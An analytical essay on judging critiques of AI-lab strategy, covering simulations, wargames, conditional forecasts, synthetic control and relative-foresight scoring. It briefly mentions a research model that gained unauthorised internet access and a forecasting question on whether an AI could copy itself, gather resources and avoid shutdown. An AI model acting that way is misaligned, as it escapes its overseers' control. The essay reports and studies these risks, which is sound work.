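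Amodei's conduct fits both accounts of what Anthropic should have done. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, including a speed limit to stop AI systems from taking over the work of improving AI. McInnis could say that this was the kind of leadership he had asked for in February and that it came years late. Karnofsky, who had argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, could reply that few people would have listened to a company that had stopped in 2024 and fallen behind. If Congress passes a strict law, Karnofsky's argument will look better, though critics could still say that an earlier campaign would have produced one sooner.

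OpenAI's pauses are a more direct test of whether a company will stop while its rivals continue. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These pauses disprove the claim that no leading company would ever stop voluntarily, but they were too short to test Wasil's example, which involved a two-year pause with a rival two months behind. Karnofsky had doubted only that a policy like the RSP would make a company slow down significantly, and the pauses don't disprove that either.

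On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment, among other complaints. The statement confirms Williams and Freund's observation that Anthropic lost some trust because of the decision. It adds nothing to the case that the critics were right in 2023, because the signatories were reacting to the same event that the critics had already counted as evidence for their view.

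On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the delay would last six weeks and that one aim was to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. The pause resembled what Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy, which was to delay releases when its safeguards fell behind, though that promise was no longer in place.

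Karnofsky's supporters can take the delay as a sign that a company with flexible rules will still hold back when it sees a good reason. Critics can answer that the reason was pressure from people like them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community. The statement calling the company unsafe had come out only twelve days earlier. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have delayed the model without that criticism, or whether the old policy would have made it delay sooner.

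Mowshowitz had said in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period, and the pause significantly hurt the company, he would publicly admit he had been wrong to expect it to press ahead almost regardless of the risk. Six weeks is hardly an extended period, the delay applies to a release and not to training, and Anthropic's share price rose on the news. Amodei has said that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A long extension while rivals released stronger models would come much closer to meeting Mowshowitz's test.

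## Can simulations, forecasts or comparison cases replace the missing history?

Nobody can go back to 2023 and run the campaign for a slowdown that Anthropic's critics wanted, but we can estimate what would have happened by running simulations or wargames, asking forecasters about both options, or looking at a similar case in which people chose differently. Each estimate applies to the real case only if some further assumption holds.

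### Scoring guesses about a simulated past

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for about forty years, compares arguments about history to a medical trial in which the researchers make up the results for the control group. He gives the example of the end of the Cold War in *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, a 2019 podcast interview from 80,000 Hours. American conservatives and liberals can disagree about what would have happened without Ronald Reagan, and neither side risks being proved wrong. Conservatives find it obvious that the conflict would have continued, while liberals find it obvious that it would have ended in much the same way.

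In a simulated world, researchers can prove claims about what would have happened wrong by going back and rerunning events. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, built its FOCUS programme on this idea. Reviews of intelligence failures often conclude that better methods would have prevented them, but *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* pointed out that there was little evidence that these lessons were "usually the right lessons".

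Tetlock took part in a round of FOCUS that used Civilization V, a strategy game in which several civilisations compete. It worked like this:

1. Computer players finish a game.
2. Forecasters study a full report of what happened in it.
3. The organisers ask what would have happened if something had been different at, say, turn 100.
4. The organisers compare the answers with what happens in the altered game.

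The forecasters could not run altered games themselves or use machine learning, which left them about as ignorant as real analysts. Tetlock, describing research still in progress, noticed that some people who knew the game very well forecast poorly, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. If that holds more widely, a critic's deep knowledge of the AI industry does not guarantee that the critic can judge what a different plan would have done.

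IARPA says that hundreds of people made predictions in FOCUS and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, report some results from an IARPA-funded competition that was probably part of FOCUS. Teams of three spent 12 hours analysing one of five simulations, which included the games Stratego and Hanabi, and answered 18 questions about altered versions of events. The researchers compared ways of combining the three members' forecasts. The best method, which also counted each member's earlier forecasts, improved the error score by only 0.0066 over weighting members equally. Giving more weight to members their teammates trusted made the score slightly worse. These figures are little guide to how often the teams were right.

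Charles River Analytics, which worked on FOCUS, developed five versions of its forecasting procedure for five sets of challenges. The company presents this as a sign of flexibility, but the five versions also suggest that a procedure may need changes even to move from one simulation to another, and applying it to the real world is a much larger step.

### Copying a saved game

In June 2026, Lee, Merrill and Karger set AI models a similar task in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. They stopped each game at turn 60, gave the models a written report of its state, asked what would happen later, and then let the game continue. The main test had 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, across 11 simulated worlds.

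Those questions asked for ordinary forecasts. In separate pilots, the researchers copied a saved game, changed one thing in the copy and ran both branches forward. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. They compared each model's original forecast with the forecast it made when told of the change, and scored both against what happened in the changed branch. Telling the models about the change improved the average error score of all nine, but the gains were small, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

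A model might also change its answers merely because a question contains the word "if". To check this, the researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a placebo condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score, where lower is better, barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. So the model did respond to the content of the change, as the researchers concluded, but its forecasts were worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. A critic of the pact could likewise see that a penalty would matter and still be badly wrong about what would follow.

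Lee and his co-authors call the pilots demonstrations, too small to fully test causal forecasting. They also warn that skill at predicting Freeciv's computer players may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do, because the game is much simpler than the real world and its computer players follow fixed rules. In their human trial, only ten people answered 24 questions, and their combined forecasts were no better than assigning equal probability to each possible answer.

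The June version also scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so luck could make a good forecast look bad. In a second *ForecastBench-Sim* paper that November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each saved world 1,000 times to estimate the probability of each outcome. They tested 24 models on three simulators. One simulated the spread of a disease, and the researchers asked how a vaccination campaign would change the number of infections. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple baseline that ignored the vaccine.

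The models did worse in Freeciv when the researchers revealed one true fact about the later game and asked the same question again. When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved it by the wrong amount, and none of them beat a baseline that used only the average rate from other games. The amount also matters for the pact. Nearly everyone might agree that a penalty would help, but the choice between a pact with a penalty and a binding law depends on how much it would help.

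These tests can help us judge whether a critique was well reasoned, because they show which ways of reasoning about alternatives tend to give right answers. To apply them to real critics, we have to assume that a method that works in a simulation also works outside it. A little evidence suggests that weaknesses carry over. When the models gave a range for a quantity in Freeciv, they set the upper end too low. In forecasts 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes exceeded a level that at most 25% should have exceeded. In forecasts of old American measles records 20 weeks ahead, 82% did. But these were ordinary forecasts, and a shared weakness does not show that skill at judging alternatives carries over.

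Someone could also simulate the pact with and without a penalty, a thousand times each. This would fill both rows of the table for the simulated firms. But the programmer would first have to decide how much a leading firm fears a penalty, which is what the red team and the pact's defenders disagree about. The simulation could still show how strong that fear must be before the pact holds, and the two sides could then argue about whether real firms fear a penalty that much.

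### Finding causes that someone else already knows

People who judge critics also rely on historians and social scientists to explain why a plan failed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its *Ground Truth* programme in response to the complaint that little is known about how accurate such explanations are. Four teams built simulations of city life, financial governance, responses to hurricanes, and geopolitical conflict. Other teams studied these artificial societies without knowing the rules behind them. They could request data and run experiments, advantages that no historian of a failed AI plan will have.

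*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports how the two teams that completed the whole programme performed over three rounds. The sample questions come from earlier slides by Naugle (2020).

| Task | Sample question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Which variables affect which others? | 0–43% of the causal links the teams reported were real, and they found 0–27% of the real ones |
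| Predict | Will a certain person survive the hurricane? | 4–75% of answers were acceptable |
| Prescribe | Which regions should get aid, to keep casualties lowest? | 25–100% of answers were acceptable |

Even with experiments, the teams found at best just over a quarter of the causal links. This is a reason to doubt confident explanations of a policy failure that rest on documents alone. Naugle and colleagues also found no clear evidence that teams with more data did better.

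The comparison is a little unfair to historians, though. The teams had to map all the causes in a society, while someone investigating a critique has to test only the flaw the critic named. The teams also had to learn from scratch how the artificial people behaved, whereas historians already understand a good deal about how executives and officials behave. But real societies are far more complicated than simulated ones. Error rates in real inquiries could be higher or lower than these, and Naugle and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how well the results generalise.

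The prescriptions are relevant to a different claim, that the critic's alternative would have done better. In the simulated city, every prescription from both teams was acceptable in the last two rounds, although the teams had found no more than 17% of the causal links. They said they had mostly ignored their causal maps when making predictions and prescriptions. A red team could therefore recommend a better plan without understanding why the existing one would fail. This evidence is thin because a prescription counted as a success in the interim slides if it moved the result in the right direction, and there were too few teams and societies for reliable statistics.

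### What a wargame can add

In a wargame, people play the sides in an invented crisis and take turns to act. The game can include things that are hard to program, such as pride or a misread message. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes one about the Arctic that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries faced a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. An old, off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia for five turns, which covered about a day of the crisis.

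When Russia answered one NATO move in the game with staged video footage and a protest to the United Nations, the NATO players split. Some wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. A planner who had assumed that the allies would stay united would have learned from watching this.

A single game can show that a plan may fail in a particular way. Repeated games can show whether it fails that way with different players, and whether a fix still works once players look for ways around it. If executives played the pact many times and whoever took the lead usually found an excuse to leave, that would support the red team's claim that any leader would be tempted to abandon the pact. Also playing the law would give some evidence about the recommended alternative.

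Measuring such a difference takes many games. If the pact collapses in 70% of games without a penalty and 50% of games with one, the organisers need about 93 games of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No group of executives will sit through 186 games. AI players could play them quickly, but if the same model plays every firm, its tendencies will affect all the games in the same way. However many games the organisers run, the result applies to real firms only if the players respond to a lead, a threat or a penalty much as real executives would.

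Organisers often ask experts whether the players behaved realistically. In the Arctic game, the attachés and some outside specialists on Russia judged the AI's behaviour, and Wolfe states that their opinion of its plausibility stood in for real Russian opponents. They recognised its mix of legal arguments, deniable operations and pressure short of war, but found the AI too logical. It made no nuclear threats and none of the sudden, disproportionate moves that some of them expected of the Kremlin.

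Experts can tell whether a wargame player's conduct resembles what they have seen or expect to see. Its accuracy depends on what Russia would do in this crisis, and no such crisis has happened that they could compare it with. Real events also sometimes look implausible beforehand. If a wargame in early 2023 had ended with nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatening to leave, as they did that November, the directors might well have called it unrealistic.

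The design of a game can also determine its result. Wolfe traces the AI's caution partly to its instructions, which included a penalty for escalation. If NATO's plan had survived the game, it might have done so only because of that penalty. The organisers could test this by changing the penalty and playing again, which is easier with an AI opponent than a human one.

### Why "if they sign" is not "if we make them sign"

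A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Before the firms sign the pact, someone could ask forecasters how likely the slowdown is to last two years if they sign, and how likely it is if a legislature passes the law instead. The two forecasts seem to fill in both rows of the table before anyone has to choose.

In the usual notation, which Lee and colleagues also use, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. The two differ when X tends to happen in unusual circumstances that also affect Y.

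Suppose that there are 200 periods of rivalry between two countries, half of them very dangerous and half fairly calm. Governments are more willing to sign an arms treaty when they are frightened, so they sign one in 80 of the dangerous periods and only 20 of the calm ones. The treaty always helps:

| | Dangerous periods | Calm periods | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster with a treaty | 40% | 5% | |
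| Chance of disaster without one | 60% | 10% | |
| Disasters where governments signed | 32 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 33 of 100 |
| Disasters where they did not sign | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20 of 100 |

A forecaster who does not know how dangerous the period is should forecast a 33% chance of disaster if the governments sign and a 20% chance if they don't. Both forecasts are correct, but they make the treaty look harmful. If governments signed in all 200 periods, there would be 45 disasters, or 22.5%. If they never signed, there would be 70, or 35%. The treaty therefore cuts the risk by 12.5 percentage points, while the conditional forecasts suggest that it adds 13. The results differ because signing is evidence that the danger is probably high.

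Prediction markets have the same problem. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. In a conditional market, the organisers cancel the trades and return the money if the condition is not met. A perfect market on this treaty would price disaster at 33 cents if the governments sign and 20 cents if they don't. Traders who bet on the treaty's true effect would lose money, because their returns depend on how accurately they estimate the conditional probabilities.

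#### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask for separate forecasts at each level of danger. The forecasts would then be 40% with the treaty and 60% without it in dangerous periods, and 5% and 10% in calm ones, which would reflect the treaty's actual benefit. This works only for confounders that someone has thought of and can measure. If a government signs because of secret intelligence, outsiders' forecasts will still be misleading.

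Decision-makers could instead publish what they know and ask for forecasts just before they choose. Their choice would then reveal less that the forecasters hadn't already considered. But few governments would publish their intelligence, and few AI companies would publish their estimates of a rival's progress.

The most reliable remedy is to leave some decisions to chance. The decision-makers announce that a coin toss will decide on, say, 10% of occasions, and the market pays out only on those occasions. Since the toss does not depend on how dangerous the period is, the prices should reflect the treaty's effect. But the toss will sometimes produce the wrong decision. With a fair coin, a government that would otherwise have signed has a 5% chance of being stopped from signing. In a dangerous period, going without the treaty raises the chance of disaster by 20 points, so the rule adds one percentage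 point to the risk of disaster. A company testing two web pages would readily accept such a rule, but a government trying to avoid a war probably would not, and it might ignore the result of a toss.

Traders would also have less reason to research carefully, since they would get their money back nine times out of ten. And lawmakers cannot decide at random whether to pass a law. The firms in the pact could more easily randomise something small, such as which of them gets inspectors first. That could show the effect of inspections, as long as inspecting one firm does not change how the others behave, but it would not settle whether a law would have been better than the pact.

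Even with randomisation, the two prices are forecasts, and only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* reviews forecasts made in 2020 of what would happen in the United States if Donald Trump won that year's election and if he did not, including Covid deaths and the size of the economy. Once the 2022 figures were available, two of the five forecasts had done better than chance. Five is too few to establish much, and the forecasts for a Trump victory in 2020 can never be scored.

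Organisers could instead reward separate panels of skilled forecasters for predicting one another's answers, which does not require an outcome. This gives the panels a reason to think hard about a plan that nobody will try. But they can all earn full marks for a wrong answer if they share the same mistaken belief about AI firms.

Conditional forecasts bear most directly on the claim that the alternative would have done better. A critic who recorded a forecast for each plan before the decision has at least made that claim precise. We can treat the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the choice only if we assume that nothing hidden influenced both the choice and the result, and that forecasters are good at this kind of question.

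### Building a stand-in from other cases

Economists often study a policy in one place by comparing it with places that did not adopt it. Sometimes no single place is similar enough, so they combine several, using a method called synthetic control:

1. Choose a result to measure, and collect several years of figures from before the policy.
2. List similar places that did not adopt the policy and were not affected by it.
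3. Give each of these places a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%, so that the weighted average follows the policy's own country closely in the years before.
4. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same average for the years after. The gap between the real country and the average is the estimated effect.
5. Repeat the procedure for each of the other places, as if it had adopted the policy. If many of them show gaps as large, the real gap may be chance.

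The best-known application studied California, which raised its cigarette tax and began a large anti-smoking campaign after a 1988 vote. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller built a synthetic California from a weighted average of other states, mostly Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic one. The researchers repeated the procedure for 38 other states, and California's gap was the largest relative to how closely each state's average had matched its sales before the programme. If the programme had had no effect, California would have had a 1 in 39 chance of ranking first.

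The same check would be very weak for AI. Suppose one leading company adopts a safety policy and five comparable companies do not. If the policy had no effect, the company would still have a 1 in 6 chance (17%) of showing the largest gap, so under this check even an enormous gap would be weak evidence that the policy worked.

The leading company may have no suitable comparison, because a weighted average of less capable companies can't exceed the most capable of them. The companies also have short histories, and a model's abilities can jump with a single release, so it is hard to tell a good match from a coincidence.

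Finding companies that a strategy didn't affect is even harder. To estimate what Anthropic's responsible scaling policy did for the company's safeguards, for example, a researcher would need similar companies without such a policy, but Anthropic's main rivals soon adopted their own. If they did so because of Anthropic, their policies would be part of the effect of Anthropic's policy, and a researcher couldn't use those companies to estimate what would have happened without it.

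When rivals react to a policy, the estimate can be wrong even if the comparison matched perfectly beforehand. Suppose country A passes a law after year 2 to slow AI training, and countries B and C do not. The figures are units of computing power that companies use for training in each country.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 (after the law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Country B | 8 | 10 | 13 |
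| Country C | 12 | 18 | 25 |
| Half B and half C | 10 | 14 | 19 |

The average of B and C matches A exactly for two years, so a researcher would conclude that the law cut training in A by 4 units. But suppose companies moved 2 of C's 25 units there from A to escape the law. Without the law, C would have had 23 units and the average of B and C would have been 18. The law therefore cut training in A by 3 units and raised it in C by 2, so the world total fell by only 1. A critic who had warned that companies would move abroad would have been largely right, and the standard calculation would have made the law look four times as effective as it was.

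The pact is harder to study than the law because every leading firm signs it, leaving no AI firm outside it for comparison. A researcher would have to build a comparison case from firms in other industries. Biotechnology or aviation firms might have followed a similar path for a few years, but they would not have faced the same foreign rival or the same sudden advances in AI.

Synthetic control could still help test one of the red team's premises, the general claim that penalties make companies follow a rule. Suppose that one American state introduces heavy fines for employers who use untested AI tools in hiring, while many others do not. If most of these employers are local, a researcher could build a reasonable stand-in from the other states and estimate how much the fines changed employers' behavior. To apply the result to the pact, we would have to assume that a firm racing to build the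 most powerful AI responds to a fine much as an ordinary employer does.

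## Can a critique be judged without knowing how the alternative would have turned out?

If every estimate of the untried plan depends on an assumption that someone can reject, it may seem that nobody can call one strategy better than another. Some sceptics about military strategy hold roughly this view. Betts replied to ten of their arguments in 2000, two of which concern the link between plans and results.

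One problem is that observers mistake luck for judgment. Before a war, a government can make a respectable case for almost any strategy, and nobody can prove which risks are reasonable. Afterwards, people praise the gamble that succeeded because they know the outcome, which the gambler did not. Winston Churchill's refusal to negotiate with Hitler in 1940 looks wise because Britain won, but Betts considered Churchill's reasoning very much open to dispute. Britain's chiefs of staff hoped that blockade, bombing and revolts in occupied Europe might defeat Germany, but these were not enough. A minister who argued for peace talks on the grounds that the chiefs' plan would fail would have been right about the plan, though few people now think Britain should have negotiated.

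The other argument is that results do not follow plans, because war is too complex for anyone to control. If so, neither success nor failure reveals much about the plan or its critics.

Betts conceded much of both arguments, but answered that chance and complexity upset many plans, not all, and that if nothing in war were predictable there would be no point in analysing it. Governments also need strategy, since force without it is only destruction. These are good reasons to keep making strategies, but they don't help anyone tell a sound judgment from a lucky one.

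### Comparing people who knew the same things

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2024) offer a partial solution in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*. They agree with the sceptics that success rates mislead. A bet with a 60% chance of winning $10 succeeds three times as often as a bet with a 20% chance of winning $100, but the first is worth $6 on average and the second $20. In foreign policy, people also disagree about how much each outcome is worth, because they weigh lives, money and national reputation differently. Researchers can, however, check what Friedman and Zeckhauser call relative foresight, which is how well a leader foresaw the consequences of a choice compared with other people who had similar information.

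Brier scores are a fair way to compare forecasters only when they answer the same question. A forecaster in the Atacama Desert, where it hardly ever rains, will get better scores than a more skilled one on Mount Washington, where the weather is very changeable.

One of their two main cases is the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011. The CIA had clues that linked a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to al-Qaida, but no direct evidence that bin Laden lived there. President Obama heard several estimates of the probability and then said it was fifty-fifty. The calculation goes like this:

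1. Collect the probabilities that people with similar information gave.
2. Work out each person's Brier score. Bin Laden was there, so the outcome counts as 1, and Obama's 50% scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Lower scores are better.
3. Find the average of the scores (0.150) and their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are (0.135).
4. Subtract the average from each score and divide by the standard deviation. For Obama, (0.250 − 0.150) ÷ 0.135 = 0.74, so he did 0.74 standard deviations worse than average.
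5. Repeat this for the leader's other decisions and average the results.

Friedman and Zeckhauser work out only Obama's result. The same formula gives the others:

| Source of the estimate | Probability that bin Laden was there | Brier score | Standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the CIA's bin Laden unit | 95% | 0.00 | 1.09 better |
| Other advisers, upper estimate | 80% | 0.04 | 0.82 better |
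| Other advisers, lower estimate | 70% | 0.09 | 0.45 better |
| CIA deputy director | 60% | 0.16 | 0.07 worse |
| Obama | 50% | 0.25 | 0.74 worse |
| CIA red team | 40% | 0.36 | 1.55 worse |

The success of the operation Obama ordered therefore counts slightly against his foresight, and more heavily against the red team's. But the CIA had set up the red team to be sceptical, so 40% may not have been what its members really believed. Friedman and Zeckhauser think one could justifiably leave out the red team's estimate. Obama's result would then go from 0.74 to 1.43 standard deviations worse than average, even though his forecast is the same. Anyone who wants to score a red team should ask its members for their private estimates as well as the case they were told to make.

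One event is also very little evidence of skill. If bin Laden had been living somewhere else, the red team would have ranked first and the head of the bin Laden unit last. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that a leader who correctly sees a 75% chance of success, when the typical adviser sees 50%, will still look worse than the adviser a quarter of the time. They compare leaders to poker players, whose skill shows only over many hands. Their example of combining four decisions has scores of −0.74, +0.05, +0.25 and +0.80, where a negative score means the leader did worse than the group. These average +0.09 (the paper mistakenly gives +0.46), so three decisions on which the leader beat the group barely outweigh one bad one.

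### What the measure leaves out

The second case is Obama's decision in December 2009 to send 30,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan. The secretaries of state and defence and the senior generals supported this "Afghan Surge". Obama doubted that it would work, questioned it through months of meetings, and approved it anyway. It failed to contain the Taliban. Friedman and Zeckhauser count the failure as evidence of his foresight, because he had expected less from the plan than his military advisers did.

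Nobody gave numbers this time, so the ranking depends on memoirs and reporting. Obama wrote in 2020 that the generals had never convinced him. Friedman and Zeckhauser find this believable because it makes his decision look worse. That is fair, but the war was going badly by 2020, so the claim also makes him look like a better judge of it than his generals. The months of argument in 2009 are better evidence of his doubts.

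Vice President Joe Biden opposed the surge and argued that a smaller counterterrorism mission would be easier to sustain politically and so more effective in the long run. He deserves the same kind of credit for his doubts about the surge as Obama does for his. But he deserves none for his claim about the smaller mission, because it wasn't tried in those years. It could have kept the Taliban out of power at a fraction of the cost, or the Afghan government could have fallen a decade earlier.

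Every choice between plans involves at least two predictions, and relative foresight can measure the accuracy of only the one about the plan that went ahead. Suppose that before the pact was signed, its chief drafter gave it a 20% chance of collapse and the red team gave it 70%. If the pact then collapsed, their Brier scores would be 0.64 and 0.09, where lower is better, so the red team did much better. Suppose the drafter also gave the binding law a 10% chance of holding, and the red team gave it 80%. They disagreed even more about the law, but those forecasts can't be scored because the law was never tried.

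The measure can also count against critics. Before Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, President Anwar Sadat's war minister was so sceptical that he refused to draw up plans, and he lost his post. The vice president, the naval commander and the intelligence staff also objected. Sadat believed that capturing a little territory would open the way to negotiations. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat the war as a clear sign that he foresaw the results better than his critics. By one account, though, he had put the chance of success no higher than 30%. If so, he, too, thought failure was more likely than not, but his forecast could still score better than his advisers' because theirs were more pessimistic.

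### Checks that need no outcome

A red team's reasoning can be graded as soon as it delivers its report. Some guidance exists for grading strategies in advance, and much of it also applies to critiques. In *Evaluating Strategies*, Miller (2020) warns against treating success as proof of quality, since a bad strategy can beat a worse one. He notes that analysts often praise the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, though another policy might have ended the Cold War sooner or with fewer deaths. He proposes judging a strategy beforehand by six qualities, including whether its means match its goals, whether its risks are stated candidly and how few assumptions it needs. Miller drew these from business writing and years of teaching strategy to officers, so they are informed advice more than tested predictors of success.

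Four checks seem most useful for judging a critique. The first is whether the flaw is in the plan as written. A grader can ask the critic to point to the flawed clause, or to the place where a missing clause should be. This catches critics who attack an early draft or a newspaper's summary. It would also catch a red team that complained of a missing penalty when the penalty was in an annex it could have read.

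The critic should also spell out how the flaw leads to failure. *Best Practices in Grand Strategy Design* (2025) calls for a "coherent logic of action" in a strategy, and a critique needs one too. A critic who says only that a pact "has no teeth" hasn't explained how it would fail. The critic could argue that a firm with a lead gains more by leaving than by staying, so it will leave, and the others will follow to avoid falling further behind. A defender can then dispute any of these steps. Perhaps the leader's customers would punish it for leaving, or the others could not catch up and would prefer to keep the pact alive without it.

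The grader also needs to know which of the evidence available at the time the critic had read, and whether the critic mentioned the cases that pointed the other way. If a red team lists five agreements that lacked penalties and broke down, but omits five that lasted, its case is weak even if the pact it criticized later collapses. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch would lose marks on this check for their one-sided charts, but they would do well on the others.

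The last check, and the one critics most often get away with neglecting, is whether they examined their own alternative as hard as the plan. Critics can easily compare a real draft, with all its compromises, to an ideal law. Miller's questions help here. Does the law have a precise goal? Would its methods achieve it, and who would pay for the inspectors? A red team that writes forty pages on the pact and a paragraph on the law may have shown that the pact is weak, but it has given the firms little reason to prefer the law.

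### Good arguments, wrong conclusions

A critique can pass all four checks and still be wrong. Careful reasoning may not make people more accurate. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that Sadat relied on instinct against well-sourced advice, and they cite an experiment suggesting that the best-known structured method for intelligence analysts may slightly reduce their accuracy.

This objection is right that a high mark for reasoning does not give the probability that the critic is correct. Estimating that probability would require comparing many graded critiques with what happened next. But some of the checks catch plain mistakes. If the penalty is in the annex, the red team is wrong about the flaw however the pact turns out. The firms also had to decide before they knew the outcome, with only the quality of the argument and the critic's past record to go on.

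Graders who know the outcome are a more practical problem. In an experiment by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people rated a doctor's decision to operate as better when told the patient had lived than when told the patient had died, even though the doctor had known the same things in both versions. Someone who grades the red team's report after the collapse will likewise find its argument clearer and its evidence stronger than they seemed before the signing. Researchers make this worse by the cases they choose. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, scholars who look for flaws in foreign-policy decisions overwhelmingly study policies that turned out badly, so they seldom see an equally persuasive warning about a policy that worked.

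Grading a critique before anyone knows the result, and keeping that grade, prevents the result from influencing it. If the result is already known, an organiser can mix critiques of failed plans with critiques of successful ones and remove the names and dates. This works for obscure cases but not for famous ones like the *Challenger* memos, which graders would recognise anyway.

### The pact critique, rewritten

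A red team can make its report much easier to judge by writing it as a set of dated statements. Suppose it delivers this version on 1 March, the day before the firms sign. The percentages are invented. Where a statement has two, the second is the red team's estimate if the missing penalty did not matter.

| Part of the critique | Statement | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | No clause in the draft of 1 March makes a firm pay anything for leaving. | At once |
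| Mechanism | A firm that is six months ahead gains more by training a stronger system than by staying. It will leave, and at least two others will follow within three months. | After a firm takes the lead |
| Early sign | Within three months of taking the lead, the firm asks for an exemption or a narrower definition of "training" (60%, or 20%). | Three months into the lead |
| Main prediction | Within two years, one firm takes the lead and leaves within six months of doing so (40%, or 5%). | Two years after signing |
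| Sign against the critique | A firm leads for a full year, stays in the pact, and outside inspectors find no secret training. The red team will then withdraw its claim. | Twelve months into the lead |
| Alternative | A law introduced now has a 50% chance of passing within a year. If it passes, it has a 70% chance of keeping the slowdown in force until the two years are up. | Only in part |

The statements are specific because a specific prediction provides stronger evidence when it comes true. They also need a referee and exact definitions, since people could disagree about what "six months ahead" means. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has a recent example of why wording matters. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system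 on safety grounds. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. The order did not count because the models had already been released. A careless definition of "leave" would cause the same kind of dispute if the pact's leader remained a signatory but moved its training to a subsidiary abroad.

The last row is of some use even before anyone checks it. Multiplying the two figures gives the law a 35% chance of success, only five points better than the pact's 30%. Writing that down might have led the red team to consider recommending a penalty instead.

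Nobody can check the 35% once the firms choose the pact. But the red team can also predict related outcomes that will be known whatever the firms choose, such as how many of the next ten technology bills with penalties pass within a year. If it predicts five and only one passes, it was probably too optimistic about the law. This tests only one premise of the advice.

Writing statements in advance also won't quickly bring the two sides to agreement. If the red team is 80% confident that the missing penalty matters and a defender is 20% confident, a request for an exemption should narrow the gap only from 60 percentage points to 49, even if both accept the percentages in the table.

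### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Researchers found the same difficulty on a larger question in the spring of 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

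For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31. Together with the researchers, they proposed about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers should shift opinion about the long-term danger. Most would have answers by 2030. The researchers turned the best ideas into forecasting questions. For each, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how worried they would be if the answer was yes.

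The median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance of catastrophe and ended with 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to new attention to AI from policymakers and the public. Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

One of the best questions for reducing disagreement between the two sides was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers paired people from opposite sides, calculated how far apart each pair would be after a "yes" and after a "no", and averaged the two gaps, weighted by how likely each answer was. For the middle pair in their ranking, the expected gap fell from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

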